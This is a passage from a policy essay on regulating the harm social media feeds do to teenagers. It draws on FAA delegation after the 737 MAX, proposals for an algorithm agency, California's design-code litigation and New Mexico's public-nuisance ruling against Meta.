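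Boeing had evidence of this pressure before the crashes. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House Transportation Committee.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in old models. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967, and a review that concentrates on what is new depends heavily on the manufacturer to identify it.

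The FAA might not have caught the flaw even if it had done all the work itself, because too few of its people understood the system. Boeing's representatives did understand it, and they asked some of the right questions. They needed a duty to report the answers to the FAA, which the House committee noted the rules didn't always require. This suggests that delegation can be useful if the delegates report directly to the agency and their employer can't punish them for it.

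FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded believed that the agency wouldn't address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much. A public agency with full legal powers can therefore defer to a company even when its own experts have found the problem.

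### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened delegation without ending it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how software that acts without a pilot's command might fail. The FAA must approve the employees who act for it and can penalise a manufacturer that interferes with their work. The FAA also can't delegate approval of a new critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS.

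Closer review takes time. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026 after almost a decade. The agency did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other new or safety-critical matters, and it required changes to the software and the system that prevents engine ice.

The FAA has meanwhile let Boeing resume issuing the certificates that individual aircraft need. It had withdrawn this authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf. From 29 September 2025, according to the FAA (2025), the agency and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, because the agency and the company had found comparable production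 quality during the previous eight months. Airways notes that this doesn't let Boeing approve its own designs.

Having the FAA and the company alternate weeks was a sensible way to test a delegate, similar to the repeat measurements that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and similar results could also mean that both sides were missing the same faults. Taking work back from the company doesn't guarantee safety either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, even though the FAA itself had issued all certificates for the 737 MAX family since 2019.

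A platform regulator could delegate similarly. The company's statisticians could analyse routine experiments, while the regulator reanalysed a random share of them from the raw data. Company employees acting for the regulator would send it any result that suggested serious harm, and the company could not dismiss these employees without the regulator's permission. The regulator would have to keep some decisions for itself, especially whether a change was too minor to test.

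### Whether a feed can be reviewed like a product

A drug on sale is the same chemical that was tested in the trial, but engineers change a platform's feed every week. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year. A single platform might make 20,000 changes in a year, and nobody could run a separate approval process for each.

Lubin and Gilbert would avoid this by reviewing the combined effect of a quarter's changes. If the EU did that for all 28 of its designated services, it would have 112 main results to review each year. This approach would also help prevent a problem seen with the MAX, where Boeing could reduce scrutiny by presenting MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. A platform would gain nothing by calling a change minor if the quarterly test included every change.

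Three months is still a long time to leave a harmful feature in place. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, hold extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. For a feed, the monitoring could track sleep or late-night use daily, and a sudden change would prompt an early look at the health surveys.

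Features also interact. Autoplay may be harmless with one ranking formula and keep teenagers up until 2 a.m. with another. Twenty features that can each be on or off make more than a million combinations, so an agency that tested features one at a time would miss most of the interactions. Aircraft regulators have a similar difficulty, since the danger of MCAS came from the combination of the software, the single sensor and pilots who didn't know the software was there. Holdout tests at least measure the combination people use.

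Howell (2026), in *Regulating Social Media Safety*, makes the more basic objection that the harm content does depends on who sees it. A loose part from a toy is dangerous to any child young enough to swallow it, but a video about food may harm someone with an eating disorder and have no effect on anyone else. The platform can't know in advance who is vulnerable. Howell concludes that the user and the platform produce the harm together and should share responsibility for it, and that banning such a video would deprive everyone else of something harmless.

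Trials can cope with the differences between people that Howell rightly points out, as they do when people react differently to drugs. Suppose a new feed lowers the mood of one girl in 20 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the others. The average falls by 0.05 standard deviations, which a large enough trial can detect even if nobody knows which girls are vulnerable. If the researchers asked beforehand about past eating disorders, they might also find out who was at risk. The company could then change the feed for only those girls, much as a doctor avoids giving penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. But it would need sensitive health information, which some girls would reasonably refuse to give.

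A baseline is harder to find for a feed than for a drug. Patients who get a placebo in a drug trial haven't usually been taking the drug for years, but most teenagers have already used a feed, and so have their friends. A holdout test only compares the new feed with the old one. Drug researchers face a similar problem when a placebo would be unethical and they compare a new drug with an existing treatment instead. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, a later one could pass its trial and still be no better than a placebo. Researchers guard against this by choosing a comparison treatment that has been shown to work. A regulator could similarly require platforms to keep a plain chronological feed, without autoplay, as a fixed comparison. This could reveal harm that the ranking software had been causing all along, although the plain feed isn't a true placebo.

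The strongest reason not to copy drug approval is the risk to speech. Officials who could delay a new feed could also delay a change in what people see before an election. American courts are particularly suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. Recalls are less dangerous to speech, because the feed is already running and the agency has to point to measured harm. Pfeiffer (2023), in *First, Do No Harm*, argues that such rules regulate the behaviour and decisions around speech rather than speech itself. That distinction is convincing for autoplay but much less so for ranking, which determines whose posts people see.

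### An agency for algorithms

Tutt wants Congress to create a federal agency that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market. It would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain what they do, from simple fixed instructions to "black boxes" and, eventually, systems that improve themselves. The agency would leave most algorithms unregulated. For others, it could set standards or require companies to disclose how their systems work. The most complex and dangerous would need approval before use. The agency could also approve an algorithm for limited purposes, such as a self-driving system for motorways only, and punish companies that used it for anything else.

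Tutt argues for a specialised agency because buyers can't judge these systems for themselves, courts would struggle to trace an injury to an algorithm and then to a person, and some failures could be catastrophic. A single national agency could also recruit experts that 50 states would otherwise compete for, and apply the same rule to software that drives a car and software that flies a drone.

Tutt's proposal includes sample standards, such as that a hiring algorithm should not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. New York's law on hiring software has no such limit. The standard for a self-driving car is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles to prove that (3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles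 an hour would take 12 years to cover that distance. Some standards are therefore almost impossible to meet before a product is in wide use.

Platforms could assign a million people to a new feed in a day, but they would have to wait months to find out whether it affected anyone's health. Requiring approval before launch would mean either long delays or decisions based on early signs such as lost sleep.

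It is also unclear whether Tutt's agency would cover feeds. Tutt notes that algorithms predicting which films people want to watch aren't necessarily dangerous if they fail. But a feed can do harm by working as intended. Tutt also recognises that algorithms might cause long-term harms that markets and courts are too slow to correct. To catch such harms, the agency would have to classify systems by their effects on people as well as by how hard they are to understand.

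The Information Professionals Association's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* compares ordinary software testing to checking a drug for contaminants without testing what its active ingredients do. The comparison is a little unfair to large platforms, which constantly test how their changes affect users, but it fits companies that measure viewing time and ignore users' health.

Pfeiffer, a policy researcher at Rutgers University, expects proposals for an approval agency to fail because governments make rules more slowly than companies make software, and a new agency would have to compete for scarce experts. Pfeiffer would instead make developers legally liable for serious algorithmic harm. Government agencies could bring cases, as could third parties on behalf of groups or society, and insurers would require good safety practices before offering cover. A developer that had followed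 current best practice would get time to fix an unforeseen problem and face lower penalties.

Liability would let companies launch without prior approval and give insurers a financial reason to examine them closely. But someone would still have to show that the product caused the harm, and the company holds most of the evidence. The protection for developers who follow best practice has the same weakness as Ofcom's codes, since a company could document an excellent process and leave its users no better off. Pfeiffer's prediction about staffing looks too pessimistic given how many people Ofcom has hired, though Ofcom doesn't have to approve products before launch.

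Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, suggests that the FDA regulate medical algorithms more flexibly and make developers disclose the information behind them, so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could evaluate them in use. This suits medicine because hospitals have the expertise to judge an algorithm and can refuse to buy it. Parents can't evaluate a feed this way, so universities or public health bodies would have to do it for them, with access to the platform's data.

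Any such agency would also need protection from politicians. Tutt's model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could originally dismiss only for good cause. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the director at will. If an agency for algorithms followed the same model, the president could dismiss its head for enforcing a limit on the harm a feed may do against a favored platform, even if Congress had given the agency a clear mandate to limit that harm.

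## American courts: California's design code and New Mexico's ruling against Meta

Even an agency well protected from politicians would have to respect the First Amendment, which limits what American governments can make companies say as well as what they can forbid. California passed a law requiring online companies to assess the risks their products posed to children, but federal courts have blocked that requirement on First Amendment grounds since 2023. In 2026, other American courts judged the harm themselves in lawsuits against the companies.

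### Why judges blocked California's assessments

In 2022 California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new product or feature that under-18s were likely to use, a company had to write a report on its risks to children. The report had to address eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content, whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether the product had features that prolonged its use. The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before children could use the product. The state's attorney general could demand the reports, and an intentional violation of the Act could cost a company up to $7,500 per child.

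NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, sued before the law took effect. In August 2024, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the assessment duty probably violated the First Amendment (Smith, 2024, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The ruling was preliminary, so the court found only that NetChoice was likely to win if the case went to a full decision.

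The judges had two main reasons. The law made companies give opinions on what material harms children, which is a controversial subject, and the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. The law also made companies act as censors for the state, because a company that reported a risk from harmful content had to plan how to shield children from it.

California replied that the law regulated how companies handled children's data and that the reports were incidental. It called the reports an incentive, since a company that completed them would get 90 days to correct violations without a penalty. The reports would also stay confidential. The judges answered that most of the eight questions concerned content or stand-ins for it, and that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads what a company must write.

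At the hearing, the state suggested that a company could assess the risk without deciding which material was harmful. Its example was a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more about them online. The judges replied that a company can't call this a risk until it has decided which posts about eating disorders are harmful. That is true of a company's written opinion, but an experiment could show, without anyone classifying posts, that a feed made students' symptoms worse.

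Because the law compelled opinions and encouraged censorship, the judges applied strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test. California had to show that no less restrictive method would protect children. The judges thought the state could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters, taught families to use them, and relied on existing criminal laws. These methods would do little about a feed of cheerful, lawful clips that gradually lowers girls' mood, because such a feed contains nothing obvious to filter and involves no crime.

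But the danger to speech was real. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the court that news about school shootings, online support groups, and posts about a death in the family could all distress a child. A company facing a penalty for each child might hide all such material.

### Which assessments could survive

The court left room for other kinds of assessment. Smith wrote that a duty to "measure and disclose" certain risks might not create a problem, but that California's version did because the risk was exposure to disfavoured speech. The opinion expressly didn't decide whether a shorter report covering only the collection of sensitive data and features that prolong use would be lawful.

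The opinion also contrasted the code with California's general privacy law, which requires businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million people to report facts such as how many customers asked them to delete information. The distinction matters in other states too. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) found that 18 of 20 state privacy laws require assessments of high-risk uses of data.

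A legislature could therefore require platforms to report measurements of structural harm instead of opinions about it, such as how many teenagers use the platform after midnight, how much longer they stay when autoplay is on, and how their mood compares with that of a holdout group. The state would choose the mood questionnaire, and the company would report the scores. A company could still object that the questionnaire implies its feed is harmful, which matters because courts are most lenient towards compelled statements that are both factual and uncontroversial. But its case would be weaker than NetChoice's, because the company wouldn't have to say which posts are bad for children.

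Requiring the company to act on the numbers would be legally riskier. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that laws restricting platforms' editorial choices must satisfy the First Amendment, and ranking posts can be such a choice. A rule requiring a platform to switch off autoplay when measured harm reaches a set level would be easier to defend than one requiring it to rank particular posts lower.

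In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued its second opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, written by Judge Smith (2026). It lifted the injunction against California's design code as a whole and against the code's requirement to estimate users' ages, because NetChoice hadn't shown how these would work across all the businesses they covered. The assessment duty wasn't part of this appeal and remains blocked.

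The court also continued to block California's restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns", interface designs that undermine people's choices. The law banned companies from using such designs to lead children into anything the company had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to their wellbeing. The judges found the restrictions too vague about what they prohibited. A numerical trigger would help meet that objection, since a company can tell whether a measured effect has passed 0.05 standard deviations more easily than whether it is "material".

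The case has returned to the trial court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California agreed to pause enforcement the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge, so the code may stay unenforceable for some time. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the code, is more optimistic in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, noting that the Ninth Circuit upheld a California law on social media addiction in September 2025.

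### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

A lawsuit can produce evidence of harm without a law requiring companies to assess it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for building platforms that were addictive and therefore dangerous to minors, and for failing to warn users. Völkerrechtsblog stresses that the jury judged how the companies engineered their systems, not what people posted. But it adds that such cases need identifiable plaintiffs and a causal chain.

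Most victims of structural harm would struggle to prove causation, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the health researcher Zachary Ward estimated that 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern wouldn't have had one without social media. On that figure alone, the chance that social media caused the concern in any one of these children is about one in five. A child with strong personal evidence could still win, but a state suing on behalf of its whole population doesn't have to identify which children social media harmed.

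New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the trial in two. A jury first decided whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the under-18s who used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. On 24 March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. This total is based on the number of young people Meta misled and doesn't measure how badly its platforms hurt them.

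Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the question of harm without a jury over three weeks in May. His 6 August decision, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), held that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal category for harm to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. The court can order whoever is responsible to abate it, which means stopping the harm or paying to clean it up.

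The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million for a five-year programme. Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* reports that $420 million of this is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment, and that the state's executive and legislature will help decide how to spend the money.

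### Why the judge compared platforms to factories

Biedscheid likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison suits structural harm because a factory can make useful goods and still poison a river, several factories may pollute the same river, and the people downstream may never have bought anything from them.

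The New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms help people keep in touch, find support and run small businesses. The judge also found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harm, so Meta has to abate the nuisance only to the extent of its own contribution. The judge found that the harm extends beyond users, too. School leaders testified that social media takes up lesson time, and a commander at the New Mexico Department of Justice described investigators burning out from working on child sexual abuse cases.

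The analogy is weaker on measurement. An inspector can test what comes out of a factory's pipe, but measuring what a feed does to people requires a comparison with similar people who don't use it. Ward combined published studies with a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusting the survey results for other influences it recorded. The adjustment couldn't remove the effects of influences the survey didn't record. A single survey also can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use more of it.

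Ward also estimated that one in ten of all 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern because of social media. Together with the 21 percent figure, this implies that about 48 percent have at least one concern and that about 38 percent would have one without social media. If mental health follows a bell curve and social media worsened it equally for every teenager, the shift would be about 0.26 standard deviations. This is more than four times the improvement that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook. Their experiment covered adults, a single platform and about five extra weeks away, so years of using several platforms could affect teenagers more. But the gap is large enough that an outside team should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on the exact figure.

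The judge had to decide whether Meta was a significant cause, which didn't require an exact figure. He also relied on psychiatrists, school staff, two warnings from US Surgeons General and Meta's internal research on compulsive use. A court can hold a company liable on evidence too imprecise to show whether harm had passed a numerical trigger.

### Meta's defence and the appeal

The judge's findings include much of the evidence in Meta's favour. Both sides showed that teenagers' mental health depends on genes, family, poverty, violence and many other factors, and New Mexico's children face more of these risks than most. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers, 73 percent also used YouTube every day and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook.

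This is a good argument for reducing Meta's share of the bill, but not for eliminating it. If five factories pollute a river, the smallest one still has to stop. The evidence would help Meta more if it showed that teenagers would have been just as unhappy without Instagram, which Meta could have investigated with its own experiments.

After the ruling, Meta said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would defend itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts". It said it would appeal, as it had after the jury's verdict. An appeal could test whether platforms' legal protections cover their design. Federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, so Meta has a reason to argue that the posts, not the features that delivered them, caused the harm. The First Amendment could also matter, because it limits court orders as well as laws.

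### A limit on hours, but not on autoplay

The judge limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and better age checks. Instagram and Facebook must hide the number of likes on minors' accounts unless a parent overrides the setting. They must also stop recommending children's accounts to adults, and block messages to minors from adults who aren't their friends or followers.

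The limit of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, is aimed at the heaviest users, and most teenagers might never reach it. According to the ruling, the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would cut that by more than a third, unless those teenagers opened an account with a false age or moved to TikTok.

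The order doesn't cover autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, even though Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's engagement features were harmful to teenagers. New Mexico had asked for limits on autoplay, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). Biedscheid reasoned that other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage against competitors. He wanted to abate the nuisance without making Meta's platforms unworkable.

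Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Huamani and Schuettler that she was disappointed because these features have played a very important part in compulsive use. The judge's reason also fits poorly with his own comparison. A factory that dumps waste to keep its prices down would lose business if it alone had to stop, but that is normally a reason to regulate every factory, not to let one continue dumping.

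A court can bind only the companies in the case. If teenagers left Instagram for an equally addictive rival, Meta would lose money, but the teenagers' health might not improve. Nobody knows how many would leave. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said that researchers don't know which features do the most harm, and that testing one feature at a time will understate their combined effect.

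The judge could have ordered an experiment to find out. Meta would have switched off all three features for a random group of teenage users in New Mexico, left them on for another, and asked both groups about their mood and their use of other apps. By the formula used earlier, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations requires 12,544 teenagers in total. Instagram had 195,453 users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, so about 6 percent would have been enough. A temporary test on so few people would barely have affected Meta's ability to compete.

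The design changes matter more than the money. The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. Courts can impose much larger sums. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about its false statements on privacy, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026).

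### Health assessments as a court remedy

Meta's obligations to the New Mexico fund last five years and include written progress reports twice a year, according to News From The States. These reports alone can't separate the effects of the limit on hours from those of the new treatment programmes or of events unrelated to Meta.

In 2025, before either verdict, Lubin and colleagues proposed a remedy that could distinguish between these. It builds on Lubin and Gilbert's idea of adding health measures to platforms' experiments, but a court would impose it on a company that had lost a case or agreed to settle. It has one part inside the company and one outside.

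The company would keep a holdout group of users who receive no product changes for six or twelve months. It would also show outside researchers its product teams' goals and a list of its experiments, with the effect of each experiment on measures of harm. The researchers could then see whether a team had launched a harmful feature to meet a target for viewing time.

Outside researchers would survey a large sample of young people for years about several platforms, without needing the company's permission. They would ask many of the same questions as the company's surveys, so if Instagram reported that bullying had halved and the outside survey found no change, the court would know to investigate. Comparing platforms would also show whether teenagers had moved to a competitor and were having the same problems there.

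The court would appoint the researchers and pay them from the money in the judgment or settlement. They would therefore be better protected than the assessor of Facebook's privacy programme, whom the company selects and hires. They could audit the company's figures on the company's systems, but would publish only results for groups. They would sample the heaviest 1 percent of users, or even the heaviest 0.1 percent, more intensively.

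The proposal doesn't set a level of harm at which the company must act. Researchers would report to the judge, who would decide how to respond. Lubin and colleagues believe that openness alone would make managers give more weight to harm, but Meta's managers refused to turn on a break reminder by default because it would probably reduce use. The court would do better to set that level of harm in the original order, when both sides can argue about it, than to face a new dispute after every bad result.

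A settlement can also include terms that states can't constitutionally impose by law. Lubin and colleagues note that American tobacco companies agreed in their 1998 settlement with the states to marketing limits similar to those that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law. A platform could likewise agree to assessments that California can't compel, giving up its objection in exchange for an end to the lawsuit. But this lets lawyers bargain in private over rules that affect millions of people. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that the public and experts have less say in such deals than in lawmaking. They add that critics blame a settlement with opioid distributors for obstructing the supply of drugs that treat opioid addiction.

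Lubin and Ward both worked on this proposal and later testified for New Mexico, so they aren't neutral judges of whether courts should adopt it. A broader survey of remedies comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a working draft by a research centre at Georgetown University and two partners. They examined nearly 100 court remedies and settlements, mostly to find measures other than money, and sorted them into three groups:

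- Governance changes how a company makes decisions, for example through risk assessments, holdout tests, audits and an independent monitor.
- Prevention changes the product itself, for example by removing infinite scroll.
- Mitigation gives people tools to limit or report harm after it reaches them.

The draft questions relying on mitigation tools because few people use them. By that standard, hiding like counts by default is a good remedy, since it protects teenagers who never open their settings. But the New Mexico order left out the preventive changes that the platforms' critics most wanted.

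Some precedents are close to what a platform would need. Opioid companies had to stop tying staff pay to the volume of drugs sold, and a court could similarly stop a platform from paying bonuses for increasing teenagers' screen time. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid has to test the accuracy of its technology every year. Meta itself agreed, in a settlement over housing discrimination, to outside verification of figures on how fairly it delivers advertisements.

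The draft recommends a monitor who can inspect records and internal systems, interview employees and require particular measurements. New Mexico had also asked for an independent monitor. Good monitoring is expensive, and the tobacco settlement set aside $52 million for it. If a court doesn't fund the monitor at the start, the monitor may have to rely on whatever the company provides.

### What courts do well and badly

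Courts are good at getting evidence from an unwilling company. New Mexico obtained Meta's figures for teenage use in the state and internal studies that Meta had no duty to publish, and its lawyers could question executives about them under oath. The ruling cites an exhibit or a page of testimony for most of its findings, so the public can see much more of the judge's reasoning than of METR's evidence on Anthropic or the European Commission's tests of TikTok.

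Each side in a lawsuit also has a strong reason to expose the other's weak points. A witness chosen to speak for New Mexico acknowledged under oath that criminals mainly use Snapchat, not Meta's platforms, for sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). A regulator that both investigates and decides a case has less reason to look for facts like that.

The same process let the judge review Meta's published assessments, which regularly report how much of what people view breaks its rules. Lubin testified that these reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how often teenagers experience them. Biedscheid found that they don't adequately inform the public of the risks to young users. Demonstrations in court also showed that the reports are hard to find, with no direct link from the home page of Meta's website.

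Neither side pays the judge, but each chooses and pays its own experts, who have some of the same incentives as auditors chosen by their clients. Cross-examination helps, although a judge without statistical training may find it hard to tell whether a well-presented analysis is sound. A court can appoint neutral experts instead, and should do so for any estimate that determines how much a company pays or which features it must change.

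New Mexico's case took 32 months to go from complaint to a judgment with remedies, and a teenager who was 15 when the state sued is now an adult. That is not unusually slow, since the European Commission took 33 months to reach even a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. The New Mexico order set no deadline for Meta to introduce the new measures, and an appeal could delay or overturn them.

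A more lasting problem is that the order protects children only in New Mexico, so Meta has to work out which users are there, probably from their internet addresses. Another state's court might set a limit of 60 hours, or ban autoplay without limiting hours. States can avoid some of these problems by suing together, as 52 attorneys general did before their settlement with Meta in 2026, but only Congress could set one rule for every platform in the country.

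Courts are also poorly equipped to follow a product that changes every week, because a judge with hundreds of other cases can't examine each launch. In five years, like counts may matter much less than a feature Instagram hasn't invented yet. An order to keep measured harm below a set level would stay useful longer than one that lists specific features, provided that a funded team of experts measured the harm and the judge stepped in only when the company missed the target or disputed the results.

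Lawsuits can also discourage the research they depend on. Meta's own studies helped New Mexico win, and lawyers at other companies can now cite the case as a reason not to start such research. A court can order the company that lost to keep testing, but it can't order companies that nobody has sued to do so.
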